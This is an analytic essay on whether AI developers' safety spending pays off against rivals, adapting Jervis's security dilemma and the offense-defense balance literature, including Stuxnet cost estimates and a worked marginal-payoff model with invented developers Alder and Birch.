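# Can the Competitive Payoff of AI Safety Investment Be Measured?

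## The claim that safety pays, and the claim that it costs

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known. They have limited money, staff, computing power and time. Capability investment is the part they use to make models that can do more, or that can do it sooner, and safety investment is another part, used to make models less likely to cause harm. Most people would count testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, or training it to refuse to help with a cyberattack, as safety investment, but the category has no agreed boundary.

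Whether safety investment helps or hurts a developer against its rivals is an open question. The competitive payoff of an investment is the change it causes in the developer's own profit, market share or technical lead, and it can be negative. A developer's situation is safety-advantaged when its next dollar would bring more competitive payoff in safety than in capability, and capability-advantaged when the reverse is true. Both terms concern only the developer's own position, so a precaution could spare the public a great deal of harm and still lose the company money.

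People at one company, Anthropic, have argued both sides. Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, expects buyers to reward caution. Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes her as saying: "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'" Dario Amodei, the chief executive, argued in TIME's *Inside Anthropic* that the way the company competes can set off a "race to the top", in which rivals improve their own safety practices to keep up. Kahn's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, in Fortune, reported that the safety focus was helping the company win over big business. Many businesses do prefer Anthropic's Claude models, but they may prefer them for their performance rather than their safety.

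Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has made the opposite claim. On February 24, 2026, the company published a new version of its safety policy and dropped an earlier commitment to pause development under certain conditions. Kaplan told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

Both claims then appeared in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. In the filing, dated October 26, 2026, the company says its focus on safety may attract large organizations that buy AI for their staff and products. It also warns investors that its precautions could make its models' capabilities grow more slowly than those of less constrained rivals. *Anthropic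 IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) highlights another risk, that the company's stance might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". By then Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over which military uses of its models it would allow.

These statements are weak evidence of how large either effect is. Companies have legal reasons to list whatever might go wrong, so a risk's inclusion shows little more than that it is conceivable. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of threats to the business in a filing of roughly 300. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), that the company played down its willingness to pay real costs for safety because it wanted to sound as much as possible like a normal business. If so,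 the filing understates those costs. Anthropic has an even clearer incentive to say that safety, its best-known commitment, attracts customers, because saying so helps it sell shares.

The two claims can also both be true. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on extra testing. The testing brings in $14 million in contracts from cautious buyers, but it also delays a release, which loses $9 million of other business. The developer is $5 million worse off. If spending the same $10 million on capability would have earned $12 million, a gain of $2 million, the situation is capability-advantaged. If a shorter delay lost only $1 million, the testing would leave the developer $3 million better off, and the situation would be safety-advantaged. In both cases the testing attracts customers and slows the developer down. Quoting executives on either side therefore can't settle which situation a developer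 is in, because that depends on how large the two effects are for a particular precaution at a particular time.

### Jervis and the security dilemma

International relations scholars have a much older argument of the same form, about whether the technology of a given time favors attackers or defenders. The classic statement is Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping lanes, but a navy of that size threatened any country with a coast to raid or trade to cut off, whatever Britain intended.

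Jervis explained the logic with a story from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if they work together, and each of them likes that outcome best. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others get nothing. A hunter who suspects that someone else might leave therefore has reason to leave first, and voicing the suspicion makes the others more likely to leave. None of the hunters is greedy or hostile, and states that only want to keep what they have can end up in an arms race the same way. Jervis thought the strength of this pressure depended largely on two variables.

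One is the offense-defense balance, which favors offense when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. Jervis split this into two questions. The first is how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar that its rival spends on forces for attack, which he tied to arms races. The second is whether a state, with the forces it already has, is better off striking first or waiting, which he tied to the danger of war in a crisis. The first question is the one that resembles an investment problem.

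The balance between offense and defense affects whether an arms race slows or escalates. Suppose fifty cents of defense offsets a dollar of offense. If one side adds $100 million to its forces, the other can restore its security with $50 million, the first responds with $25 million, and the responses keep shrinking. If it took two dollars of defense to offset a dollar of offense, the same $100 million would lead to a response of $200 million, then $400 million, with no natural stopping point. The intuition is clear, but scholars have disagreed ever since over whether calling attack or defense "easier" has a definite enough meaning to be measured.

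Jervis's other variable is distinguishability, or whether outsiders can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. If the weapons that protect a state are useless for attack, it can arm itself without frightening other states. Peaceful states can then recognize each other by the weapons they buy, and they get warning when a neighbor starts buying offensive ones. A treaty banning offensive weapons also becomes an obvious option.

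Jervis acknowledged that the line between offensive and defensive weapons is hard to draw. Fortifications are defensive because they can't move. But Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses covering the battlefield, even though anti-aircraft missiles look just as defensive as forts. At the disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga held that the answer depends on which end of the weapon one is looking at. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that practical people could still see that some things were well to one side of the line, even if it couldn't be drawn precisely. Jervis leaned toward Simon's view and thought that one can often at least judge whether a weapon is more useful in attack or in defense.

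The two variables give four possible worlds. In the worst, offense has the advantage and offensive postures look the same as defensive ones. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors, and attacking is the best way to protect what they have. Jervis called this world "doubly dangerous" and thought Europe before 1914 came close to it. In the second world, the postures still look alike but defense has the advantage, so one side's build-up adds more to its own security than it takes from its neighbor's. He thought most periods of history looked roughly like this.

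In the third world, offense has the advantage, but states can tell offensive postures from defensive ones. They can arm defensively without alarming each other, but they all have to keep watch because an aggressor could still win. Jervis's only example is hypothetical, with two superpowers relying on missile submarines at a time when hunting submarines has become very effective. The fourth world, where defense has the advantage and states can tell the postures apart, is "doubly stable".

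Jervis's account of 1914 matters for any attempt at measurement because he argued that states act on the balance they perceive, even when they are wrong about it. Europe's leaders believed that offense had a large advantage, but trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming one. If the leaders had understood the technology they already had, Jervis argued, the first decade of the century would have belonged to the fourth world. Instead, they armed and mobilized as if they lived in the first. AI developers presumably act on their perceptions too. A company convinced that caution will lose it the lead may become less cautious, whether or not it is right.

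### Ray's version for AI developers

Alex Ray applied the scheme to AI in a short online comment, *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis’ Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Ray replaces offense with capability, roughly the ability to use AI systems for strategically powerful actions, and defense with safety, which means that the systems an organization controls do not present a catastrophic threat. The world is "capabilities advantaged" if organizations that invest disproportionately in capability gain a strategic advantage, and "safety advantaged" if those that invest disproportionately in safety do. The second variable becomes whether an outsider can credibly determine how an organization divides its effort between the two.

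| Who has the advantage, and can outsiders tell the two apart? | Jervis, on states | Ray, on AI organizations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offense or capability; no | Doubly dangerous | Doubly dangerous |
| Defense or safety; no | A security dilemma, but states' needs may be compatible | A strategic dilemma, but rivals may still reach an equilibrium without conflict |
| Offense or capability; yes | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; states get warning | No security dilemma; others can respond to an organization that obviously pursues capability, and warnings can lead to negotiation |
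| Defense or safety; yes | Doubly stable | Doubly stable |

Ray guessed that AI organizations are in the first row. The comment offers no data for this, and Ray described the comparison as lightly held and only lightly studied. Ray's main concern was distinguishability. If researchers study safety and capability with much the same methods and experiments, an outsider who watches them work can't tell which one the organization is pursuing. States face a similar problem with missile interceptors, which an army can also fire at targets on the ground.

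Ray also had doubts about the whole exercise, writing in the comment that the analogy "feels weak" and doesn't fit the original theory in a number of ways, and that the result is interesting but not really a valuable strategic insight. In a footnote, Ray added that it was hard to tell a convincing story in which real safety, rather than the appearance of it, brings an advantage. An organization that merely seems careful can also attract recruits, public support and partnerships.

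Ray did not spell out the misfits, but two of them change what there is to measure. In Jervis's theory, defense acts directly on offense, as when a fort stops an army, so "advantage" can be roughly measured by the sum needed to offset a dollar of a rival's spending. Safety investment does not offset a rival's investment. If Anthropic doubles its testing, OpenAI's next model will be just as capable. The nearest exception is guarding a model against theft, which does deny a rival something. Any payoff has to come through third parties, such as a customer who switches or an engineer who would rather work somewhere careful. These people respond to what they believe about a developer, which is why Ray's worry about appearances is important.

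The analogy also fits poorly because arming and safety investment affect others in opposite ways. One state's weapons threaten its neighbors, while one developer's safety investment protects others, including its rivals, because a serious accident could harm people who never dealt with the developer. In a passage that Nolan quotes, Anthropic warned investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. A developer that prevents such an incident gets only a small part of the benefit, and one that skimps bears only a small part of the risk. Developers are therefore tempted to leave safety spending to others, which is a different motive from the fear that drives Jervis's states. Winning the market also doesn't make a developer safe in the way that a strong enough defense protects a state, since even the most careful company can still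 suffer from a careless competitor's mistake.

A smaller difficulty with treating capability as the weapon is that customers buy it and developers use it for safety work. Anthropic states in its filing that its models increasingly perform the company's research, including safety research, so a dollar spent on a stronger model may also buy some safety. The analogy is still useful for separating two questions that people tend to confuse: which investment brings the greater return, and whether outsiders can see which one a company has made.

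### Markets or rules

The answers affect how much governments need to do. If developers are in a safety-advantaged situation, they have a selfish reason to invest in safety, and a government could leave much to buyers while helping them see which products are safer. In a capability-advantaged situation, a developer that spends more on safety by itself loses ground to its rivals. Even well-intentioned developers would then be under constant pressure to spend less, and safety would depend on rules that bind all the rivals or on an agreement that each of them can verify. Such rules work partly because position is relative. If every frontier developer must accept a month's delay, none of them loses its place to another, although a rival beyond the reach of the rule would still gain.

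*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft on competition between states, cites a long literature in which competition and harm to outsiders together lead to more risk-taking. Actors rush to deploy a risky technology because they expect a competitor to get the benefits of being first if they don't. According to the draft, researchers had not adequately studied when this pressure is severe and when it is mild, a question that a measurement of competitive payoff would address.

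Anthropic's own conduct suggests that the answer may differ from one precaution to the next. In June 2026 the company wrote that "it would be good for the world to have the option to slow" AI development (quoted in Buntz 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). But Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that the company would pause only if its competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same. Mowshowitz found a similar split in the prospectus: Anthropic will host embedded outside evaluators unilaterally, while the rest of its proposals for pacing development have to apply across the industry. The company seems to believe that it can bear the competitive effects of some precautions alone, but those of a slowdown only if its competitors slow down too. This is evidence of what Anthropic believes about its situation, and that belief could be mistaken.

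Even good evidence that safety pays would not show that markets supply enough of it. Chakravorti (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, criticizes the filing for saying little about the risks to everyone else and proposes a second kind of prospectus to cover them. Like investors, buyers focus on risks to themselves. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its clients' records, but it has much less reason to pay extra for one that is harder to use in an attack on someone else's power grid. A developer could therefore profit from the first kind of safety while neglecting the second, and a regulator who learned only that "safety pays" would not know which kind the market was already providing.

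## Defining the quantity to be measured

Anyone who wants to measure whether safety pays has to decide first what would count as paying. International relations scholars were slow to take the equivalent step. In *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984), the political scientist Jack Levy reviewed what they had written about the offense-defense balance and found that they were using one name for several different things. Four meanings were common, and the last two correspond to Jervis's two questions:

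- **Ease of conquest.** Offense has the advantage when an army can easily defeat its enemy and take territory.
- **The character of weapons.** Offense has the advantage when the main weapons of the time are better at moving and striking than at holding ground.
- **Relative cost.** Offense has the advantage when it is cheap compared with defense.
- **The incentive to strike first.** Offense has the advantage when striking first is better than waiting.

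These definitions can give different results for the same weapon. A nuclear missile on a submarine can strike almost anywhere, so its character looks offensive. But it can't occupy territory, and because it would survive a surprise attack, it removes much of the enemy's reason to launch one.

Levy also found that a hypothesis could be plausible under one definition and a tautology under another. Take the claim that states are quicker to strike first when offense has the advantage. If "advantage" refers to the character of weapons, historians can test the claim by looking for cases that contradict it. If it refers to the incentive to strike first, the claim comes close to saying that states are quicker to strike first when they have more reason to.

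Researchers could easily make the same circular argument about AI developers. Suppose a researcher claims that developers spend more on safety in safety-advantaged markets. The claim is true by definition if the researcher calls a market safety-advantaged because developers there spend a lot on safety. Judging the market by profits instead makes the claim testable. The circularity is less obvious when an observer sees a careful company doing well, concludes that the market rewards safety, and then uses that conclusion to explain the company's success.

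### Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio

Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann answered the critics in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998). They defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If the defender has spent $1 billion and the attacker would need to spend $3 billion, the ratio is 3. A higher ratio favors the defense. Calculating it doesn't require classifying individual weapons as offensive or defensive.

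The ratio has a definite value only under certain assumptions. The most important is that both sides use their forces about as well as they can. Without this assumption, a country that lost because its generals planned badly would make attack look cheap for every country. The analyst also has to fix the attacker's goal, since seizing a border province costs less than conquering a country. The ratio is also specific to a pair of states. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones, 2001) summarizes this approach as one in which the ratio depends on the pair's geography and nationalism, on technology, and on how much conquered resources add to the conqueror's strength.

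Glaser and Kaufmann argued that analysts could estimate the ratio because military planners already regularly assess which side would win a given campaign with given forces. Analysts could find the ratio by repeating the assessment with increasingly large attacking forces until the attack just succeeds. The result would be rough, but for many purposes it is enough to know which side has the advantage and whether the advantage is large.

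Lynn-Jones imagined doing this with real soldiers. Each year the US Army would give one commander a fixed sum to buy weapons and troops and defend a position at its training center in California. A second commander would attack with larger and larger budgets until the attacks succeeded in, say, 70 percent of trials. The sum the attacker needed would be that year's balance. Lynn-Jones compared the result to an inflation index, which tracks a basket of goods that most people don't regularly buy but gives some idea of the trend. The number would be somewhat arbitrary but useful as long as the rules stayed the same from year to year.

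The assumption of competence matters for AI developers too, because a company can waste its safety budget. If it pays for tests that no customer understands, the poor return is evidence about that company's choices, but much weaker evidence about safety investment in general. A researcher therefore has to choose between measuring the payoff of safety spending as developers actually do it and the payoff if they did it well. Past sales and costs can only show the first. A government that expects to improve developers' practices, for instance by publishing a standard test, would want to know the payoff of safety spending done well.

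### How much to include

According to Lynn-Jones, critics complained that Glaser and Kaufmann's definition of the offense-defense balance ignores how the factors in a war interact and confuses the balance with power and skill. These complaints were part of a wider dispute over what the balance should include.

On the narrow view, which Lynn-Jones associates with Jervis, only technology determines the offense-defense balance. New weapons tend to spread quickly, so the whole world has a single balance at any time, and a change in it could help explain why wars become more common everywhere. Stephen Van Evera took a broader view, equating the balance with how feasible conquest is and counting military doctrine, geography, domestic politics and diplomacy among its causes. This is closer to what a government thinking about war wants to know. But critics objected that nobody could measure a balance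 with so many causes, and that its main prediction, that war is more likely when conquest is easy, becomes a tautology. Another version treats military skill and the way states use their forces as the most important factors, so each pair of states has its own balance.

Lynn-Jones concluded that scholars should stop looking for "the" offense-defense balance and accept that they have several theories about several balances.

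The payoff of safety investment can also be defined narrowly or broadly. A narrow measure would cover only how buyers respond to a safer product, with laws and public opinion held fixed. A broad one would add engineers' preference for careful employers, investors' worries about lawsuits, and the political backlash that Anthropic warned of in its prospectus. The company's profits reflect all of these, so the broad measure is closer to what its managers care about. But it could change after an election even if no customer had changed their mind, and someone who saw only the total could easily mistake this for a change in demand. It seems better to measure the parts separately and then add them up, as long as nobody presents one part as the whole.

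### Two estimates for Stuxnet

Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, went further than Glaser and Kaufmann in tying the balance to particular cases. Slayton argued that the balance depends on who is attacking whom, how skilled each side is, and what each is trying to do. Sweeping claims that cyberspace favors the attacker, which most scholars and policymakers believed, are therefore misguided in Slayton's view. Breaking into a network to copy files can be cheap, but sabotaging a machine through its computers requires knowledge of the machine itself, much of which engineers never write down.

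Slayton's test case was Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel built to damage Iran's uranium enrichment centrifuges. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), Slayton summarized the estimate that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions on defense. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), a policy brief based on the article, she attributed most of the attackers' expense to intelligence gathering and estimated that the worm delayed Iran's program by less than three months.

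Malone (2012) had earlier reached the opposite result in *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Malone estimated that the attack cost $4.7 million and the defense $34.3 million, or about seven dollars of defense for each dollar of offense. The attack figure covers ten people's pay for four years, their computing, one centrifuge to test on, and an extra 25 percent for secrecy, but leaves out the spying that Slayton thought was the main expense. For the defense, Malone averaged three guesses at Iran's yearly nuclear budget, which gave about $440 million, and assumed that Iran spent the same share of it on security as the US nuclear weapons agency does. That share includes physical security as well as computer security.

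Malone's own inputs can give the attacker a large cost advantage, a large disadvantage or almost no advantage, depending on what counts as defense and for how long. The US agency spent about $25 million of its $9.9 billion budget on information security. The same share of Iran's budget is about $1.1 million a year, in which case the attackers would have outspent the defenders by roughly four to one. Malone also compared four years of attack with one year of defense. Over the same four years, information security would have cost Iran about $4.5 million, nearly the same as the attack.

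Slayton's estimate is more believable because it includes the intelligence work, but she described it as retrospective and accurate only to an order of magnitude. Successful intruders rarely reveal their false starts, which are part of the cost. The same is true of a developer's abandoned safety projects, so a researcher who counts only the precautions that ended up in a product will underestimate what the developer spent on safety.

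Comparing costs alone also leaves out the value of the outcome, and an attack that costs ten times as much as the defense can still be worth making. Slayton proposed subtracting the cost of an operation from its value for the attacker and for the defender, then comparing the two results. She estimated that both sides valued Iran's nuclear program at around $10 billion a year, far more than either spent on Stuxnet, and thought that leaders were therefore unlikely to have focused on costs. At that valuation, three months of the program would be worth $2.5 billion. This is an upper limit on what the attackers gained, because the real delay was shorter and the program was only delayed, not lost.

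Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objected that Stuxnet was probably an outlier and that the whole framework was a shaky foundation. Slayton replied that people study influential cases, such as Chernobyl, without assuming they are typical. That is a good reason to study Stuxnet, but it doesn't show that the result applies to other attacks, and Slayton herself said it couldn't be generalized to all of cyberspace.

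A measure of AI safety's payoff that followed Slayton's approach would cover one precaution by one developer competing with specific rivals. For example, it might be the amount of business from banks that Anthropic gains or loses to OpenAI by letting outsiders test its models. This is much easier to estimate than the payoff of "safety" in general, but the result might not hold for another precaution or for a developer with a different reputation. A general claim would require several such estimates pointing in the same direction.

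### A formula

Suppose a developer divides a fixed budget between safety spending, *s*, and capability spending, *k*. Its competitive payoff, *W*, depends on both. Write ∂W/∂s for the payoff from one more dollar of safety with capability spending unchanged, and ∂W/∂k for the payoff from one more dollar of capability with safety spending unchanged. The developer is safety-advantaged if

∂W/∂s − ∂W/∂k > 0

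and capability-advantaged if the difference is negative. With a fixed budget, every extra dollar for safety has to come out of capability, so the difference is what the developer gains by moving one dollar from capability to safety.

People who say that safety pays often mean only that ∂W/∂s is positive. Daniela Amodei's remark about customers could support no more than this weaker claim.

A developer that cares only about *W* will keep moving money toward safety as long as the difference in the formula is positive, and back toward capability if it turns negative. If it spends on both and has judged the returns correctly, it stops where the difference is zero. At that point it is neither safety-advantaged nor capability-advantaged, even if its customers value safety highly.

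In an example with invented numbers, a developer divides $100 million between safety spending, s, and capability spending, k. Its payoff is W = 20√s + 60√k, with all amounts in millions of dollars. The square roots give both kinds of spending diminishing returns. The marginal payoffs, ∂W/∂s = 10/√s and ∂W/∂k = 30/√k, are equal when the developer spends $10 million on safety and $90 million on capability.

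| Safety spending | Capability spending | Payoff | ∂W/∂s − ∂W/∂k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | $99 million | $617 million | +7.0 |
| $10 million | $90 million | $632 million | 0 |
| $36 million | $64 million | $600 million | −2.1 |

An analyst who compared the $1 million company with the $10 million one would conclude that safety pays, while an analyst who compared the $10 million company with the $36 million one would conclude that it costs money. Both would have correct figures. The three companies have the same customers but differ in how much they have already spent.

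A company may spend $36 million on safety because it misjudged the market or because it values safety for its own sake. Suppose each dollar of safety spending is worth an extra amount *v* to the company, on top of any profit. It then stops where ∂W/∂s + v = ∂W/∂k, so the difference ∂W/∂s − ∂W/∂k is −v, and the company is capability-advantaged by choice. In the table, that company acts as if a dollar of safety spending were worth about $2.10 to it beyond what the dollar earns. If Anthropic is as willing to bear real costs for safety as Mowshowitz suspects, its last dollar of safety spending probably loses it money, even if its buyers reward caution generously.

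The payoff can't be inferred from spending levels alone, because a high level may come from high returns, from the company's values or from a mistake. Military behavior is a poor guide to the offense-defense balance for similar reasons. States can misjudge the balance, as Europe's leaders did before 1914. They might also attack for other reasons, such as a claim to territory, according to a commentary from the Cato Institute.

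One can also write the payoff as a cost ratio, closer to Jervis's question about offsetting a rival's dollar. Let *r* be a rival's capability spending, which reduces the developer's payoff. The ratio is

R = (∂W/∂s) ÷ (−∂W/∂r)

or the number of dollars the rival must spend on capability to cancel the gain from one dollar of the developer's safety spending. If the safety dollar brings in $3 and each dollar of the rival's capability spending takes away $1.50, R is 2.

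The developer is safety-advantaged only when a dollar spent on safety has a higher ratio than a dollar spent on capability, so an R above 1 isn't enough by itself. Replacing ∂W/∂s with ∂W/∂k gives the ratio for capability. If the developer's capability dollar would bring in $4, the rival would have to spend about $2.67 to cancel it, and capability would be the better buy. The cost ratio also depends on Glaser and Kaufmann's assumption of competence, this time applied to the rival, because a rival that wastes money would need to spend more.

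### An example in which the sign changes

The formula does not specify what *W* is. For example, two developers, Alder and Birch, might each sell $500 million of AI services a year. Alder can spend the last $10 million of its budget on safety tests or on capability.

If Alder pays for the tests, some hospitals that had avoided AI begin to buy it. Hospitals are slow to sign contracts, so Alder gains $10 million of sales in the first year and $50 million in each of the next two. The results also reassure hospitals about AI in general, so Birch gains $30 million of sales in each of the second and third years. If Alder spends the money on capability instead, its next model comes out a month sooner and takes $40 million of sales from Birch in the first year, $30 million in the second and $10 million in the third. Alder earns the same profit on every dollar of sales, so the choice that brings in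 more sales also brings in more profit.

Finally, suppose that over the three years Alder has a 3 percent chance of an accident that would put it out of business, and that the tests would reduce that chance to 1 percent.

| What counts as Alder's payoff | $10 million on safety | $10 million on capability | Alder is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra sales in the first year | $10 million | $40 million | Capability-advantaged |
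| Extra sales over three years | $110 million | $80 million | Safety-advantaged |
| Extra sales over three years, if Birch copies the tests | $60 million | $80 million | Capability-advantaged |
| Share of the two companies' sales over three years | 50.8% | 52.7% | Capability-advantaged |
| Technical lead | No change | One month longer | Capability-advantaged |
| Chance of avoiding a ruinous accident | 99% | 97% | Safety-advantaged |

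Most of these rows describe the same facts about the companies and their customers. Only the row in which Birch copies the tests adds a new event.

The time horizon matters because the two investments pay off at different speeds. An executive who has to raise money next spring may reasonably care most about the first year, unlike an investor who plans to hold the shares for a decade. Studies that rely on quarterly sales will tend to miss slow gains like the hospital contracts, and so will studies that rely on share prices just after an announcement, unless investors foresaw those gains.

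Alder's better choice here depends on whether we measure sales or market share, because the tests enlarge the market for both companies, while the better model mostly moves customers from one to the other. To maximize its absolute profit, Alder should pay for the tests even though Birch benefits too, but Birch's gain counts against them if what matters is Alder's position relative to Birch. Defining competitive payoff as profit, share or lead covers both views, so researchers have to specify which they are using. Profit is the natural measure for studying whether shareholders would accept more safety spending. Technical lead fits better if, as some people in the industry believe, whoever first builds much more powerful AI will gain a decisive advantage, since a month's lead could then matter more than any number of hospital customers.

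Survival is the hardest of these to measure because ruinous accidents are rare and a company can fail in other ways. If Alder fell far behind Birch, its investors might abandon it, so capability spending would also protect its survival. The table omits that risk, and the sign in the last row could change again if the list of dangers were narrower or broader.

The row about copying concerns whether to hold the rival's behavior fixed. When Birch starts running the same tests, it wins half of the hospital contracts that Alder would have had in the second and third years, and Alder's gain falls from $110 million to $60 million. But if Birch could also respond to a better model from Alder by speeding up work on its own, cutting Alder's gain from capability to $45 million, safety would again be the better choice. The partial derivatives in the formula hold Birch's spending fixed, so a forecast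 of Alder's earnings has to add the effect of each of Birch's responses.

The better Dario Amodei's "race to the top" works, the sooner rivals adopt the leader's precautions and the less the leader gains from having been first. A small payoff measured after rivals have caught up could therefore mean either that buyers never cared about safety or that they cared so much that every developer had to provide it.

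The cost ratio also changes. Suppose that each dollar Birch spends on capability would take $8 in sales from Alder over three years, the same rate at which Alder's capability spending would take sales from Birch. Birch would have to spend $13.75 million to cancel the $110 million that Alder gains from $10 million of tests, so the ratio is about 1.4. Alder's own capability spending has a ratio of 1. After Birch copies the tests, the ratio for safety falls to 0.75.

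All the figures so far concern Alder's next $10 million. The average return on all its safety spending to date could be quite different. The first few tests might prevent an embarrassing failure and earn back their cost many times over, while the hundredth earns almost nothing. Averages also have the interaction problem that critics raised against Glaser and Kaufmann. A model that can do nothing useful has no buyers however safe it is, and a very capable one that leaks its users' records may have few. Because sales depend on the combination of safety and capability, there is no correct way to divide the total between them. Asking what the next dollar would add avoids this problem, and it is also the question a manager has to answer when deciding what to spend.

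### Measuring only the change

If the level of the payoff is too hard to measure, one can ask instead whether it is rising or falling. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) takes this approach. It finds no consensus on whether cyberspace favors the offense, so it considers only how AI might shift the current balance. A change can be easier to measure than a level because some errors cancel. If a method always overstates the payoff by $20 million, the difference between two years is still correct.

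Scholars also disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in cyberspace. *Deception and Detection* argues that defenders have more to gain from automation than attackers. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that the most capable models may become so expensive to run that defenders can't afford to use them across all their systems, while an attacker can concentrate on one part. These arguments concern different mechanisms, and both could be operating at once.

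Measuring the change in the payoff also can't replace measuring its level for every purpose. Suppose moving a dollar from capability to safety cost a developer $3 last year and costs it $1 now. The payoff has improved by $2, but the developer still loses money by moving the dollar. A government deciding whether it can leave safety to the market would need to know about that remaining loss.

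## Deciding what counts as safety investment

Comparing the next dollar of safety spending with the next dollar of capability spending requires telling the two apart. Social scientists call this "coding", which means assigning real cases to a theory's categories by a stated rule. A good rule lets two people working separately reach the same answers. Scholars of the offense-defense balance had to code weapons and whole periods of history, and they ran into many of the problems that anyone sorting an AI developer's projects will face.

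### Van Evera's eight periods

In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) tested whether war is more likely when conquest is easy, or when leaders believe it is. To score each period, he judged each of the causes in his broad definition of the offense-defense balance. For diplomacy, he asked whether strong neutral states would join the weaker side against an aggressor and whether defensive alliances worked. He then assessed what people at the time believed about these causes. His scores for the great powers are below, where "medium" means that conditions were intermediate or favored offense in some ways and defense in others.

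| Period | Military conditions favored | Diplomatic conditions favored | Overall, conditions favored | Leaders thought they favored | Amount of war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1792 | Defenders | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Aggressors | Medium | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
| 1816–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–71 | Medium | Aggressors | Aggressors | Aggressors | Medium |
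| 1871–90 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Aggressors | Defenders | Aggressors | High |
| 1919–45 | Aggressors | Aggressors | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

The amount of war closely matches what leaders believed, but only loosely matches actual conditions. The difference comes from the period from 1890 to 1918, because Van Evera, like Jervis, thought Europe's leaders had misjudged the offense-defense balance.

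The scores would be hard for anyone else to reproduce, though. Van Evera described them as his own estimates and gave each factor roughly the weight that standard histories give it. He scored 1792 to 1815 as favoring aggressors overall because military conditions favored them and diplomatic conditions were medium, but he scored the period before 1792 as only "medium" even though military conditions favored defenders and diplomatic conditions were again medium. There may be good historical reasons for the difference, but a second coder using only the rule could not have reached both scores.

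When Van Evera scored the periods, he also knew which ones had been violent, as did the historians whose weights he borrowed. Someone who knows this may see an offensive advantage wherever there was a lot of war, without intending to cheat. It would be hard to find a coder who knows enough European history to score these periods but doesn't know when the wars were. Researchers who study AI developers can avoid this problem more easily, by having people code the projects before showing them the sales figures.

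### Lieber's four technologies

Individual technologies are no easier to code than periods. According to *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden 2021), offense-defense theorists have generally agreed that mobility favors attackers, who have to travel, while firepower favors defenders, who have to stop them. By that rule, railroads should favor the offense, but Van Evera coded them as defensive. In the First World War, defenders could rush reinforcements along their own lines, but invaders could not use them because track widths differed between countries and retreating defenders destroyed the rails.

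Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, challenged the whole rule with four cases: railroads, the improvements in artillery and small arms, the tank, and nuclear weapons. Under that rule, railroads and tanks should have helped attackers, while artillery, small arms and nuclear weapons should have helped defenders. Lieber argued that defenders also need mobility, to reinforce a threatened point and to counterattack, and that attackers also need firepower, to break through before reinforcements arrive. *War and the Engineers*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of Lieber's later book on the same four technologies, summarizes the results. Armies used the new mobility for both defense and offense. They also found ways around firepower, by taking cover from guns and, in the nuclear age, through brinkmanship.

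Lieber conceded that technology can occasionally favor one side, but concluded that beliefs about the balance have little effect on the likelihood of war. This contradicts the closest match in Van Evera's table. In Lieber's account, Prussia in the 1860s and Germany in 1914 and 1939 attacked because their leaders wanted more power, and they used whatever technology they had.

The reviewer, Damon Coletta, objected that Lieber tested technology by itself, while Van Evera had combined it with doctrine. Van Evera argued that attackers regained the advantage before the Second World War through tanks together with blitzkrieg, a doctrine for using them in fast, deep advances. Showing that tanks alone favor neither side doesn't refute that argument. Coletta added that Lieber's preferred explanation, the balance of power, is about as hard to measure, because it also depends on things like skill and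 geography.

Blagden goes further and argues that calling a technology offensive or defensive is meaningless without saying where people will use it. The German army that overran France in 1940, for example, could not cross the English Channel. Blagden also argues that states' motives for war are political, and that the offense-defense balance affects whether they act on those motives because it affects whether they expect to succeed.

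To show that the concept is still needed, Blagden turned to offensive realists, who reject it. They argue that oceans stop armies, that blitzkrieg makes conquest possible on land, and that states keep looking for ways to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them. These claims all depend on how hard attack is relative to defense. This is a good argument that even the critics need the concept, but a coder can't use it to decide what score to give 1871 or 1914. Blagden also agrees with the critics that a state's weapons don't reliably reveal its intentions.

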